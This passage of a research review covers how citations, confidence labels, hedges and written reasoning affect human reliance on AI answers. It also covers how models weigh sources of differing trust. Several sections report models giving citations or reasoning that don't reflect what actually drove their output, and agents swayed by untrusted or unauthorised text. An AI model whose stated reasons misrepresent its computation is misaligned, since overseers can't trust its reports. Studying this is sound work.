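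A better test would keep the task the same and change only what the person can verify. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) came close, with 210 British participants and recordings of people solving puzzles with an AI. In the recordings, a human helper describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and the AI picks one from 24 confusingly similar pieces. The helper can't see which one it picked. Participants took the helper's role, read the conversation up to a certain turn, and chose whether to accept the AI's move or intervene.

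Participants who read the AI's original messages accepted 79.0% of right moves and 78.3% of wrong ones, so they essentially couldn't tell them apart. Another group read the same messages with a precise description of the chosen piece added. This group accepted only 57.1% of wrong moves but still accepted 78.6% of right ones. The description gave participants something to compare with the helper's instruction, without making the AI sound any less confident.

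Fok and Weld argue that an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters little for a single decision. On this view, a post-rationalised citation can serve the buyer well, provided the clause is current and contains the delivery term. Faithfulness matters more when she wants to predict how the assistant will handle the next contract.

### Confidence displays and hedges

A confidence display is meant to adjust how much people believe an answer, but it gives them nothing to verify, so its usefulness depends on the accuracy of the underlying confidence estimate. In Li and Aral's experiment, some participants saw answers with low-certainty passages highlighted in orange, and some of these answers also had high-certainty passages highlighted in green. Both versions reduced trust and willingness to share compared with unmarked answers, and the reduction was larger with orange alone.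 The highlighting also led people to click less and spend less time on the answer, although designers presumably intend such warnings to encourage closer scrutiny.

People also disagree about what confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and showed them designs for confidence labels and percentages. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during their interview. Seeing "85%" could therefore either prompt the furniture buyer to open the contract or persuade them not to bother.

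Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple force calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. For example, the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw a high or low confidence signal, shown as a label, a percentage, a chat bubble or wording that accompanied source icons. Others saw source icons alone or no indicator.

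People who saw a confidence signal rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 3.77 for answers marked high confidence and 3.62 for answers marked low confidence. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the signal was unrelated to whether an answer was right, yet it made the same small difference to ratings as being right did.

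The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator had no significant effect on trust, but the answer's correctness had a very large one. This is only weak evidence against confidence displays, because people need an estimate of the chance of error before they act on an answer, not after they learn whether it was right. High-confidence answers lost somewhat more trust than low-confidence ones after the reveal, so a company that overstates its model's confidence may lose more trust when users discover errors. The experiment measured only opinions, and participants had no decision to make and no source to open.

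Poelitz and colleagues measured something closer to a decision, namely whether people accepted an AI's moves. One group saw the precise descriptions plus hedges, phrases expressing doubt. Using the answer key, the researchers put the hedges only on wrong moves, covering about half of them. Acceptance of those moves fell from 59% with descriptions alone to 34%. Another group saw the same kind of hedge wherever the AI's probabilities were widely spread over several pieces, a rule a real product could use.

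The table shows acceptance rates for each group in the experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. The last column shows the share of sound decisions, in which participants accepted a right move or intervened on a wrong one. It combines the acceptance rates based on the AI being right on about 36% of moves.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
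| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | about 43% |
| Added description | 78.6% | 57.1% | about 56% |
| Description and perfectly placed hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | about 67% |
| Description and the AI's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | about 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | about 68% |

Perfect hedges brought people roughly to the level of those who could see the board. The AI's own hedges left them slightly worse off than the description alone did. The AI hedged on 42 moves, of which 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of the right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong ones also fell, from 57% to 41%, but that change could be due to chance. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

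The overall drop in acceptance of right moves, compared with descriptions alone, was not statistically significant, and the researchers report the 87% to 49% figure only as a description of the data. The AI's hedges were also unusually poor. Of the moves it hedged, 69% were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a warning that is close to noise. A better signal might well produce results between those of the two hedging groups.

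Even a good signal may not help if the person and the AI find the same cases hard. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which people sensibly relied less on low-confidence recommendations but made no better decisions overall, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

### When checking is worth the cost

Much of this behaviour makes sense if checking has a price. Let p be the chance, as the person sees it, that an answer is wrong, and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Let c be the chance that a check would catch the error, and k the cost of the check. Accepting the answer unchecked costs pL on average. Checking costs k and still leaves an average loss of p(1 − c)L from errors that slip through. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

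p × L × c > k

To use invented figures, suppose a wrong delivery date leads to 100 minutes of phone calls and rescheduling for the buyer, and a check catches nine errors in ten. With no citation, she thinks the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and finding the delivery term herself takes 15 minutes. A citation makes the answer look more reliable, so her estimate falls to 2%. Checking then takes three minutes if the citation opens the whole forty-page contract and she has to find the clause, or half a minute if the relevant line is printed beside the answer.

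| Display | Chance of error, as she sees it | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 10% | 9 minutes | 15 minutes | No |
| Link to the whole contract | 2% | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | No |
| Relevant line beside the answer | 2% | 1.8 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Yes |

The link to the whole contract cut the time a check takes to a fifth, but she still doesn't check because the link also made errors seem a fifth as likely. If her estimate had stayed at 10%, a check would have been worth nine minutes to her and she would have opened the file. If the assistant really is wrong 10% of the time, she loses an average of six minutes per answer by not checking. A citation makes checking more attractive only when it cuts the checking time by a larger proportion than it cuts the perceived chance of error.

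The rule also helps explain the effects of the other displays. An explanation with nothing to verify lowers p and barely changes k or c, so people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, as they did with Theta. When an explanation contradicts itself, a reader can catch the error with almost no effort. A hedge raises p, which helps if it does so mainly for wrong answers.

Low checking rates in experiments may be weak evidence of how people behave when a mistake matters. Ding and colleagues paid participants two dollars, and Kim and colleagues paid every participant $3.75, including those excluded from the analysis for careless answers. With L close to zero, the rule predicts almost no checking, so the people who did check were probably curious or conscientious. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, and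 38.9% gave high stakes as a reason. But people may overstate their diligence in a survey, and click rates in real products are a better guide to what they do.

The orange highlights fit the rule less well. If they made participants think an error was more likely, participants should have checked more, but they clicked less and moved on sooner. The rule leaves out a third choice, disregarding the answer. A participant who doubts an answer about inflation can rate it lower and go to the next one without losing anything. The buyer needs a delivery date and can't just move on, so an orange highlight would more plausibly lead her to check the contract.

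The rule also implies that accepting a wrong answer isn't always a mistake in judgment. Fok and Weld separate "outcome-graded" reliance, which is appropriate only if the AI turns out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60%, deferring is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI fails. The definition of overreliance used here still counts that occasion as overreliance, so the aim can't be to drive the rate to zero regardless of the consequences.

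### When a display improves decisions

The results for Theta show that the AI's accuracy determines whether people with sources do better than they would by accepting every answer. Participants with sources and no explanation were correct 73.4% of the time when Theta was right and 31.8% when it was wrong. If those rates held and Theta were right 90% of the time, participants would be correct about 69% of the time (0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8), while someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, participants with sources do better than someone who accepts every answer only if Theta is right less than about 54% of the time.

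People would probably reject fewer answers from an assistant they found to be right 90% of the time, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows the problem with judging a display by overreliance alone, because a warning that makes people reject more of everything will reduce overreliance and can still make their decisions worse. In the puzzle experiment, about 64% of the AI's moves were wrong, so a participant who intervened every time would have made a sound decision about 64% of the time. Only the groups with perfect hedges or a view of the board did better.

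Explanations can look better than sources if the AI is accurate enough. With the rates in the first table, participants with explanations alone would do better than those with sources alone once Theta was right more than about 75% of the time, because they reject fewer right answers. This would be mainly because they deferred more, not because the explanations had improved their judgment, and they would do better still if they deferred completely.

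A display has to help the person separate right answers from wrong ones with less effort than doing the work herself. Fok and Weld use an invented example to show that even a poor AI can then be useful. In it, a person sorts images correctly 80% of the time and an AI only 10%, but she can always recognise the AI's right answers. She accepts those and sorts the other images herself, which raises her accuracy by two percentage points, to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

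The person also needs enough knowledge to recognise a right answer. Anyone can see that a line crosses the wall of a maze, but a highlighted area on a prostate scan helps only someone who knows where the prostate is. Some evidence can also prove a claim but not disprove it. A correct route proves that a maze has a solution, but a faulty route doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, the line from clause 7 lets the buyer confirm that the contract gives ten working days, but not that no later amendment changed the term. A provenance display with the contract's date and version would partly help her check this.

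This makes quotations look more promising than bare links, since readers don't have to search the source themselves. Interviewees in Warren and colleagues' study also preferred designs with excerpts from the source because these took less effort to check, and one said she would probably skip a link if she was in a rush. The same researchers cite earlier work in which evidence in a dropdown menu improved people's engagement with sources.

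Highlighting text within the answer has had more mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite one experiment in which people found answers easier to validate when the text was marked by how factual it was. In another they cite, marking uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. None of the experiments described here compares how a quotation and a bare link affect both checking time and correct decisions. The example of the buyer suggests that the choice between them could determine whether she checks at all, so this comparison may be the most useful experiment still to run.

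### What short online tasks miss about experts

Nearly all of these participants were new to the task and worked alone for a few minutes on questions that someone else had chosen. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people couldn't answer. An experienced buyer, by contrast, knows that hinges rarely arrive in two days, so she can spot some errors without opening a source. When she does open the contract, she knows which clause to look for. Results from people who know little about the subject don't show whether sources add less for her, because she already catches the obvious mistakes, or more, because she can use them faster.

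Workplace sources also differ from the web pages behind Theta's answers. Those pages were relevant and mostly accurate, so a person who read them had a good chance of finding the truth. Company files contain old versions, exceptions and drafts, so a careful reader can check an answer against an outdated contract and approve it with more confidence than before.

Experts also usually learn how things turned out. But Theta's users got no feedback, and participants in the puzzle study judged recorded conversations, so a poor choice had no effect on the next move. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which people's acceptance of a model's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the model's stated confidence. An expert's experience with the assistant over several months could therefore influence them more than any label on the screen.

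Experience can also reduce checking. After the 297 correct answers out of 300 in the earlier example, the buyer can reasonably put the chance of an error at 1%. With the same 100-minute loss and a check that catches nine errors in ten, each check prevents an average loss of 54 seconds. She would still glance at a line printed beside the answer, but she would stop opening the contract. An eight-question experiment in which half of the answers are wrong can't show how people behave once errors become that rare.

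## Experiments that remove citations, quotations and reasoning from a model's work

Suppose a model reads a contract and tells a buyer that the delivery term is "ten working days", with a link to clause 7. Removing the link takes away the buyer's quick way to check the term, but the model may lose nothing because it still has the contract in its input. An ablation, which removes one component of a model's work, can show whether the model's answers get worse without it. If they don't, an agent has little reason to produce that component for its own use.

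Most of these experiments test question answering on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The results are only a rough guide to agents, because these models are small for 2026 and answering one question is much simpler than placing an order in several steps.

### Correctness with and without citations

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how well models handle long documents when they answer with and without citations. GPT-4o graded the answers for correctness on five sets of tasks. The researchers first removed the citations so that GPT-4o couldn't reward an answer for looking well sourced. The table gives average scores out of 100.

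| Comparison | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same questions and answers, one without citations in its training data | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no special training in citation | 60.2 | 71.7 |

Neither row isolates the effect of citations. The first compares two separately trained models, and a two-point gap could easily come from differences in training. The second uses the same model twice, but both scores without citations come from an earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues (2024), so prompts or grading may have differed. About half of the 11.5-point gap comes from a single set of tasks, on which the score rises from 39.4 to 67.8. On summaries of government reports, the model scored 62.1 with and without citations. These figures are only weak evidence that citing improves answers, and they give no sign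 that it makes them worse.

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, found that a model trained on answers containing citation markers answered correctly less often than one trained without the markers. They suggest that the markers draw the model's attention to symbols and disturb patterns it learned earlier. Because this effect comes from training, removing the markers from a finished answer won't restore the lost correctness.

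### Removing the check and removing the evidence

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, removed parts of a working system without retraining the model. Their system answers a question from five retrieved passages in three stages:

1. The model writes an answer with citations. A separate model then judges whether the cited passages support each statement, and the system drops the statements that fail.
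2. The model takes each passage separately, decides whether it is useful and, if so, answers the question from that passage alone. The separate model checks these statements too, and the software attaches the citations itself, since it knows which passage the model was reading.
3. The model merges the surviving statements into a final answer, with the original passages still in its input.

The researchers ran the ablation with Llama3-8B on 948 ambiguous factual questions from the ASQA dataset. They measured correctness as the share of expected answers that appeared in the response. The citation score combines precision and recall, as Liu and colleagues' measure does.

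| Version | Correctness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.63 | 77.73 |
| Without the initial answer | 39.24 | 73.55 |
| Without evidence selection | 38.57 | 75.43 |
| Without citation verification | 41.59 | 68.91 |

Removing verification, which mainly protects the reader, lowered the citation score by almost nine points but correctness by only 0.04. Removing evidence selection, which made the model work through each passage, lowered correctness by about three points.

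But the correctness measure probably understates the effect of verification. It counts only the expected answers that appear, so deleting a false statement can't raise the score. Suppose the assistant writes that delivery takes ten working days and adds, wrongly, that the supplier delivers on Saturdays. This answer would score the same as one without the error, but an ordering agent could act on the Saturday claim and schedule the work for the wrong day.

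Besides producing citations, the evidence stage gives the model up to five extra attempts at the question, each with less text to distract it. The three-point loss therefore shows the value of those extra attempts, on one model and one collection of questions, rather than the value of citing a source.

### How one model comes to add a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see which components control whether a citation follows an answer. They gave the model each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one of the same form. The instructions told it to cite only information taken from the document. After the word "Kampala", the model tends to open a bracket for a citation in the first run and to write a full stop in the second.

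The researchers then used activation patching, which copies the numbers that a component computed in one run into the other run. They measured how strongly the model preferred the bracket to the full stop, and calculated how much of the difference between the runs the copy had restored:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

For example, if the preference is +4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and +1 after patching, the score is 3/6, or one half.

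No single component controlled the citation. Corrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one head typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Several conditions apparently have to hold at once, and one seems to be a simple match between names. The question about Uganda has the same wording in both runs, yet patching the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activity at the answer word, "Kampala", wasn't among the most decisive, though it probably would be if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there.

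Van Dort and Heuss also tried to repair faulty citations. When the model had left out a needed citation, they took the components that promote citing and multiplied their output by 1.2. This restored more than 90% of the missing citations with a negligible effect on the answers. Turning other components down removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of correct answers. In this setting, then, one can largely switch citations on or off without changing the answer.

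On harder questions the two processes are less separate. When Van Dort and Heuss applied the same amplification to 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document, answer correctness rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Some of the components may also help the model use its documents, or the amplified model may phrase answers in a way that is more often marked correct by automatic scoring. The researchers didn't trace how the model produces answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap, and they studied only one model.

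Still, the name-matching result suggests how post-rationalised citations could arise, since a match between the question and the document can lead the model to cite the document even if it could have answered without it.

### Cited sources and influential sources

A more direct test removes the source and looks at what happens to the statement. Chuang and colleagues turned this into a score, which they also use as a training reward. They compare how probable the model's own statement is with the full context, without the cited sentences, and with only the cited sentences. "Drop" is the fall in log probability when the cited text goes, and "hold" is the change when everything else goes:

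- drop = log p(full) − log p(without cited text)
- hold = log p(only cited text) − log p(full)

Their sum is log p(only cited text) − log p(without cited text). The table shows the score for "ten working days", calculated from invented probabilities using natural logarithms.

| What produced the statement | Full contract | Without clause 7 | Only clause 7 | Drop | Hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
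| Mostly the clause | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mostly training | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The score separates the two cases, but it can miss a source's influence when sources repeat each other. If an email in the same file also gives ten working days, removing clause 7 may change very little even if the model was using it.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) applied a cruder version to the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model received ten documents, answered correctly and cited the two that support the answer. The software then removed each document in turn and regenerated the answer. It scored each document's influence from 0 to 1, based 80% on changes in the answer's words and 20% on changes in its citations. Seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential, and one of the two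 cited documents didn't.

This finding is less damning than it sounds, because "influential" here means at or above the median score for this one question. Average influence was 0.97. If that average covers all ten documents, none can have scored below about 0.65, so even the cited document with "weak" influence changed the output a lot. The measure also responds to wording. "Yes" and "Both men were American" mean the same thing here but share no words, so replacing one with the other would score at least 0.8. The system also allowed the model only two citations, so most of the influential documents had to go uncited. Finally, this is a single case. Faizan and Alharthi evaluated answers and citations on 7,405 questions but left out the influence test because it would have needed about eleven runs per question.

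*Citation Failure* gives much broader evidence that models use documents they don't cite. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that affected the model's output, and they ask models to cite the supporting ones. They then count how many of the necessary documents each model cited, using only the questions it answered correctly. The table shows three of the 18 models.

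| Model | One document needed (RepliQA) | Two to four documents needed (MuSiQue) | Synthetic news, usually two documents needed (NeoQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

A missing citation on MuSiQue is ambiguous, because the passages come from Wikipedia and the model may already know some of the facts. For example, it may know that Kinshasa is the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and need only the document about a coup there. That explanation doesn't apply to synthetic news, where the events are invented. If a model correctly combines two of these events but cites only one article, it either used the other article without citing it or guessed correctly. Citations can therefore omit sources that influenced the answer, as well as include sources that didn't, although the gap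 is much smaller for the strongest model.

### Quotations before the answer

The results so far mostly concern citations that come after the statement they support. A model generates each statement from the documents, the question and everything it has already written, so such a citation can't affect its own statement but can affect the next one.

Chuang and colleagues improved citations without changing the answers by choosing the citations after each statement was written. They generated ten candidate citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest score, which raised the average citation score from 73.8 to 77.5. Products that add citations in a separate final step leave the answer unchanged for the same reason.

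Yu and colleagues instead built citation markers that help the model write the next sentence. The reader still sees a number, but the model represents each marker internally as an average of the representations of the words in the cited document. The marker therefore gives the model information about the document's contents. The system requires special training, which increases attention from later text to earlier markers. On ASQA, correctness was 48.8 with these markers and 40.9 with ordinary ones.

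A developer who can't retrain a model can ask it to pick out relevant passages before it answers. This seems likely to help with a question about delivery in a forty-page contract, because the line about delivery would then be right next to the answer. But the evidence is mixed, and the results depend a lot on whether the model can still see the rest of the document.

Qian and colleagues tested a method that gives the model short extracts instead of full passages. Across four collections of questions, average correctness was lower with extracts for all five models, by 0.8 to 6.3 points. Yu and colleagues report a much larger loss on ASQA, from 38.6 to 20.2. They also tested "Attribute First, then Generate", which scored 18.4. In this method, the model selects its evidence, then plans and writes each sentence from it. If the model selects clause 7 but misses an amendment on page 30, it can't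 recover the amendment later.

The full VeriCite system keeps the passages and adds the selected evidence. It raised correctness on ASQA for all five models, by 1.5 to 4.5 points, compared with answering directly with citations. This is the best support here for the idea that gathering evidence first can improve an answer without further training. But on ELI5, a collection of "how" and "why" questions, it lowered correctness for all five, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. Results were mixed on questions that require combining documents, perhaps because the system processes each passage separately.

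In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from quotations. They asked models to follow each claim with a document name and an exact quotation. On biomedical questions with short factual answers, the score for overlap with a reference answer was 36.74 without citations, 42.22 with them, and 52.63 when software also matched slightly misquoted passages to the source. Each quotation comes before the next claim, so it could have helped the model write the rest of the answer.

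Their results for yes-or-no questions make this explanation doubtful. The score on those questions rose from 38.61 to 81.77 when the prompt asked for citations, but the models usually answered yes or no straight away and cited little or nothing until later. Citations written after the answer can't have improved it. Some other difference between the two conditions, such as the prompt or the answer format, probably raised the score, and it may also explain part of the gain on the factual questions. A fairer test would keep every document in the input and ask the same model for quotations before the answer, after it, or not at all.

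### Reasoning as computation and as explanation

The same order matters for explanations. Suppose the factory needs its hinges by Friday the 30th, delivery takes ten working days, and one weekday before the deadline is a public holiday. The agent has to count back eleven weekdays, to Thursday the 15th. If it writes down the holiday and the total before it gives a date, the reasoning is part of the calculation, like sums on paper. If it gives the date first, the reasons that follow are only a report of how it chose the date. They may be accurate, but they can't correct a wrong date and may make it seem right.

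Researchers could test whether an agent uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and letting the agent continue. If they change "one public holiday" to "two" and the date moves to the 14th, the agent was using that line. If the date stays at the 15th, the agent ignored the line, however sensible it looked. Deleting all the reasoning instead measures how much the agent gains from writing before it answers. The agent could gain a lot and still leave out some of what led it to the date.

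An agent usually keeps its earlier text in its input, however, so a reason it wrote after Monday's order may influence Tuesday's. If the agent wrongly wrote that the supplier delivers on Saturdays, the mistake can affect later orders even though it had no effect on the date in Monday's order. A developer who deletes explanations to reduce computation may improve or worsen the agent's behavior in later steps.

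The models tested by Buchmann and Gurevych offer some indirect evidence that reasoning works as computation. Llama-3.3-70B, which answered without a reasoning stage, got 52.8% of the synthetic news questions right, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that reasons first, got 77.4%. On RepliQA, where a single document states the answer, they scored almost the same, 79.4% and 80.2%. One would expect this pattern if reasoning helps a model combine facts but adds little when it only has to find one. However, the two models also differ in their training, and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B reached 71.7% on the news questions without reasoning. Testing one model with and without reasoning would give a much better estimate of the effect of reasoning.

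Reasoning that helps a model reach an answer can still be a poor explanation of it. Van Dort and Heuss compare their results on citations with earlier work on chains of thought by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025). As they describe it, a model's text can look like a faithful account even when its internal computation differs. This applies even to reasoning that comes before the answer, which can influence the answer but may omit other influences. A manager who reads the ordering agent's reasoning can catch a miscounted holiday, but can't conclude from sensible reasoning that nothing else affected the order.

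## Experiments on whether models heed the sources they are shown

Suppose the ordering agent finds two delivery terms for the same hinges. The current contract gives ten working days, and an email copied from a trade forum gives five. A buyer would follow the contract because of where the number came from, and a provenance record can give the agent the same information. The record helps only if the model weights the contract more heavily than the email. Researchers can test this by changing only the text's stated source.

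### The same statement with two labels

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, ran this test on 450 tasks in which a model chooses an agent's next action. They wrote 250 of the tasks and adapted the rest from existing collections on customer service and calling software functions. Each task supplied eight pieces of information, such as the user's current request, a trusted lookup result, an old memory or another customer's record. The researchers separately examined three decisions per task, which tool to use and what to enter in two of its fields, because a source can matter for one decision and not another. For example, an old email address in memory is irrelevant to whether to send an email, but the model could enter it in the recipient field instead of the right address.

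In the main experiment, each prompt included one added statement that supported either the right action or a competing one. If the right action was to exchange items in an order, for instance, the competing action was to cancel the order. A plain-text label marked the statement's source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. The prompt also contained a policy on which kinds of source could settle the decision.

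Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, chose different actions under the two labels in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. Only the label differed within each pair, so these figures measure the models' response to it. The lower figure for supporting statements is unsurprising, because the rest of the prompt already favours the right action and losing one more reason for it matters little.

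When the label on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of decisions went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong, so the models mostly responded in the intended direction. Some of the actions in the 4.0% had been counted as wrong only because the model followed a statement labeled as trusted.

Most labels changed no action, so the researchers also measured how strongly four of the models favoured the right action. They summed the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), over the tokens of the right answer, where q is the probability that the model gave to each token. A trusted competing statement lowered this score by 2.079 on average, and an untrusted one lowered it by 1.098. The models therefore gave the untrusted statement less weight, but it still lowered the score by more than half as much as the trusted one. A model that fully followed the policy would have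 shown no drop for the untrusted statement.

The following example applies those average drops to an action with a one-token name and an invented starting probability of 96%.

| Competing statement | Log-odds | Odds of the right action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.178 | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| Labeled untrusted | 2.080 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Labeled trusted | 1.099 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The right action is the most probable in every row, so an agent that always takes the most probable action would exchange the items all three times. Untrusted text can therefore have a large effect on the score but rarely change what the agent does.

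The untrusted competing statement did change some actions, though. Across the five models, the error rate was 6.7% with no added statement and 9.5% with an untrusted competing one. Extra text alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, because the error rate with an untrusted supporting statement was only 6.0%.

Untrusted text can influence a model more when better evidence is missing. In one task, the user had approved two bags for a flight, but an old preference in memory gave four. Qwen3-4B answered two when it had all the information. When the researchers removed the user's approval, it answered four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two. Liao and colleagues found this pattern of right, wrong and right again in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. In those cases the model evidently still had enough evidence to answer correctly, but the unauthorised text led it to a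 wrong answer. Because the researchers removed all the unauthorised competing text at once, they can't say which piece was responsible. The ordering agent could make a similar mistake if its search missed the contract and returned only the email.

The written policy cut the models' error rate from 14.9% to 9.5% when the competing statement was labelled untrusted. Two thirds of that reduction came from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%. The policy also reduced errors when the competing statement was labelled trusted, and the share of actions that differed between the two labels barely changed, from 5.1% to 5.4%. The policy seems to have made the models stick more closely to the original evidence without making them much better at telling trusted from untrusted sources.

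These tasks deliberately mix good and bad evidence, so 5.4% and 2.4% aren't failure rates for real products. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and much stronger models now exist. The label was only text in the prompt, whereas a product could get the same information from its retrieval software.

### Impossible statistics

A source's content can also reveal that it is unreliable. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this on six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated customer retention, the return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease, and then gave its own estimate. One source disagreed with the others, and the researchers varied how that source supported its estimate.

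In some of the retention chats, the source claimed to have studied 2,400 customers and reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a retention rate of 75%, the width should be about

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The reported interval was therefore nearly 60 times too narrow. The researchers measured the source's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

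If the others average 82%, the source reports 49% and the model settles on 60%, the influence is −22 / −33, or 0.67.

A plausible description of the method made the lone source much more influential, and valid statistics added further influence. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones, while jargon from the wrong field added almost nothing. The models therefore responded to whether the method made sense for the question, but much less to whether the numbers were possible.

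When Pradhan and Goley asked for a statistical review of the claim on its own, every model identified the flaw in the confidence interval at least 95% of the time. An impossible p-value in the advertising chats was much harder to spot, and no model identified it more than 23% of the time. In the retention chats, Opus 4.5 questioned the statistic in 15.4% of its written reasoning, but endorsed the source anyway in 65% of those cases. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the interval as suspiciously tight but still gave the source significant weight, and settled on 52–55% when the others were near 82%.

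Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts that told the models to check the sources. A general instruction to think critically did not help. The most detailed prompt was a checklist of specific statistical flaws to look for. The table shows the lone source's influence with and without the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
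|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The paper concludes that such prompts produce "blanket skepticism", but these figures look more encouraging. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models (from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4). But the checklist also led Opus and Sonnet to give less weight to valid statistics, and Qwen and OLMo to give more weight to impossible ones. It also required someone to know the flaw in advance, and a developer who knows it could have ordinary software calculate the interval and flag the source before the model reads it.

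### Source types and repetition

*Trust, but Don't Verify* concerns how a source presents its evidence, while *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examines the kind of source. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's profession, and asked which value was right. They invented the sources too, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about a real newspaper. The researchers then measured how much adding source names to the tables changed the probability of each answer.

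All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one without. Eleven of them ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. That seems a reasonable starting assumption, but the experiment can't show whether it leads to better answers, because neither of the values the models chose between was true.

Repeating the weaker source's table was enough to reverse the preference. Schuster and colleagues compared three ways of giving a social media claim more support against a government source:

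| Support for the social media claim | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Agreement from a second person can be a reason to believe a claim, but the models responded mostly to repetition by the same person, which adds no evidence. The ordering agent could be misled this way by accident, because company files often contain several copies of an old price list and only one copy of the current contract.

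Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect in the government and social media comparison from 33.2 points to 7.2. The researchers tested only this small model. The whole experiment also used multiple-choice answers with no step-by-step reasoning, so a model that reasons before it answers might do better or worse.

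### References, hedges and labels in front of a model judge

An ordering agent should consider where a delivery term came from. A language-model judge comparing two finished answers usually has much less reason to consider sources, because it can assess the answers themselves. Developers also use these judges to score citations during training, so any bias in them can spread to the models being trained.

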